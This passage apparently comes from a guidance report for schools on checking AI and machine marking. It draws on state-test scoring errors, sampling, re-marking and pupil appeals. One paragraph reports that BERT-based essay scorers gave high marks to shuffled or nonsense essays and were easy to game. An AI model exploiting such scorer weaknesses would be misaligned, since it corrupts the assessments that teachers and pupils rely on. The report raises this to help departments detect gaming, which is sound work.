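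The Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* explains that the two states' answers go into a single pool for scoring, and identifies the essay software as Project Essay Grade. This is a trained scoring model that calculates about 850 features of each essay. It is not a language model, though news reports called it AI. It had passed its tests before live use, with a QWK of 0.79 to 0.94 against human markers.

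Accounts of the human checks conflict. Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* says that people also score 10% of essays in grades 3 to 8 as a check. According to the Rhode Island report, people scored the 10% of essays on which the software was least confident, and this produced no pairs of human and machine scores to compare. A random 10% would have included about 140 of the 1,400 faulty scores, and people should have noticed an essay that got a 0 but deserved a 6. If people saw only the least confident scores, a badly wrong but confident one could have reached the school unchecked.

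The human markers had closer supervision. Five percent of the answers they scored were checks with known scores, and the markers could not tell which ones these were. If a marker's results on the checks were unsatisfactory, the contractor cancelled that marker's scores and had others re-mark the work. Texas, which also uses a trained scoring model, sends people a random sample of answers as well as the low-confidence ones (TEA), so it can compare their marks with the model's.

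A school's half-termly check would probably have missed the Massachusetts fault too. At an error rate of 0.19%, a random sample of 50 has only a 9% chance of containing a faulty score. Sampling can reveal a general decline in accuracy, but schools will usually find rare, severe errors only when somebody who knows the pupil thinks a mark looks wrong.

There seems to be no comparable public account of a classroom marking tool failing, but nobody collects reports of such failures across schools, so they may not be rare. Teachers in the Washington State pilot, for example, found a 10-point test marked out of 20, and presumably corrected it and carried on.

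### What to do about a fault

Suppose the December check finds 10 errors in 50 answers. Six of them are undeserved marks for a lit splint, and the supplier changed the model on 3 November. The department should then:

1. Stop using the model for this kind of question, and mark by hand or give whole-class feedback.
2. Trace the affected marks. This is possible only if the department has kept the answers and recorded the date, model version, prompt and mark scheme for each quiz.
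3. Re-mark the work, starting with any marks that have reached a report or a decision about sets.
4. Tell the pupils which answer was wrong and teach the point again. Tell parents too if a report or a decision relied on the mark.
5. Record the cause, the number of pupils affected and what has changed, and send this to the supplier.
6. Test the corrected system on fresh answers before using it again.

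How much to re-mark depends on whether the department knows the cause. If the fault affects only the splint question, which six classes of 30 answered once, rereading those 180 answers takes 45 minutes. If nobody knows what went wrong and the classes have taken three ten-question quizzes since the change, rereading all 5,400 answers would take more than 22 hours. That is hard to justify for practice quizzes, so it is better to tell pupils that the marks are unreliable, delete them from the markbook and go over the questions in class.

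The note to pupils can be short: "Since 3 November the program has been giving a mark for a lit splint. The splint has to be glowing. Please correct your answer."

A single very wrong mark, such as a 0 for an essay that deserves 6 out of 7, should also lead to an investigation, even if the latest sample contained few or no errors.

### How a pupil can question a mark

"Contestability and redress" is one of the UK's five principles for regulating AI. In a classroom, a pupil can contest a mark by putting a question mark beside it and writing one sentence explaining which part of the answer deserves credit. A teacher then replies within a week and records the outcome.

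The teacher should re-mark a queried answer without knowing the model's mark, but can usually infer it from the query, because few pupils complain about marks in their favour. To prevent this, the department can hide the answer among four or five others to the same question and ask a colleague to mark them all. This takes under two minutes for short answers.

Complaints are a poor measure of accuracy by themselves. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that requests to rescore written answers on the Texas state reading tests, which are not low-stakes, rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores after the latest reviews, twice as many as the year before, but the share of requests that led to a higher score fell from about 31% to 21%. This suggests that schools had become more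 willing to request rescoring, not that the marking had got worse, and an education researcher quoted there gives the same explanation.

The software had given 58% of the Texas scores that were later raised, but it marks up to three-quarters of the answers, so the figures do not show that it marked worse than people. The comparison is rough, because people mark the answers that are difficult for the software and schools choose which scores to query. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that about a third of the tests Dallas queried in 2025 received higher scores. A Texas court was not persuaded that results like these proved the scoring was faulty, since written answers do not have one precise score.

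A system that waits for complaints also favours pupils whose parents or teachers know how to complain. Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has partly dealt with this by having people rescore reading-test essays, without waiting for a request, when a pupil is one point below the next performance level. Scheduled reviews also help. The Texas Tribune reports that in an annual review, experts rescored short typed answers and raised enough results to improve the ratings of nine schools and five districts. The scoring engine had marked none of those answers, so simpler kinds of marking need checking too.

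Pupils seldom report undeserved ticks, so a teacher could give the class five minutes to look for one, with no marks lost for finding it. Pupils should probably swap papers and cover the marks first, so the ticks don't influence them. No published trial seems to have tested this.

### Slower effects on teachers and tests

Some damage could take years to appear. Williamson lists the loss of marking expertise, pupils learning to game the system, and narrower or stagnant assessment as risks in public examinations. Most of these risks are conjecture for low-stakes work in schools.

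The risk that pupils will write to suit the machine has the most evidence behind it. Williamson cites a comparison of scoring engines in which those built on BERT, an early language model, gave undeservedly high scores to essays with shuffled words and to nonsense written in complex language, and were easier to fool than older feature-based software. This is evidence that some systems can be gamed, but not that pupils do it or that current models are equally easy to fool. In a Year 8 class, the sign of gaming would be more answers that list every gas test. The teacher can state in the mark scheme that a wrong addition cancels the mark, and read some of the answers that got full marks.

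Teachers might also start choosing questions because the model marks them well, though nobody seems to have measured this. It would be a problem in science, where drawing a circuit or planning an experiment is part of the subject. A department can compare the share of quiz marks given for explanations, diagrams and practical work this year with the share before it adopted the model. If that share has fallen from 40% to 15%, for example, the quizzes are testing less of the course, even if every mark is correct.

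Teachers may also lose marking skill, particularly new teachers who have never marked without a model. The 50 blind answers are too few to keep anyone in practice, so each teacher should mark at least one full class set by hand every term. Departments can also borrow a test from the American state programmes, where markers must match the agreed score exactly on at least 70% of a set of ten answers before they score real ones. New teachers could take the same test using stored answers from the first trial. If two experienced teachers agree less each year on the same kind of work, the department may be losing the shared standard it needs to judge the model.

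Teachers who use the model may also come to know less about their pupils' work. A teacher who used to read 30 quizzes and now reads 60 selected answers sees less of what each pupil can do, but could spend the time saved talking to pupils, and may learn more from that than from marking another quiz. A department can get some idea of the effect by asking teachers to name, before they open the results of the next quiz, the five pupils most likely to struggle with it. If teachers who mark by hand predict this clearly better than those who use the model, the teachers who use the model should read more of their pupils' work themselves.
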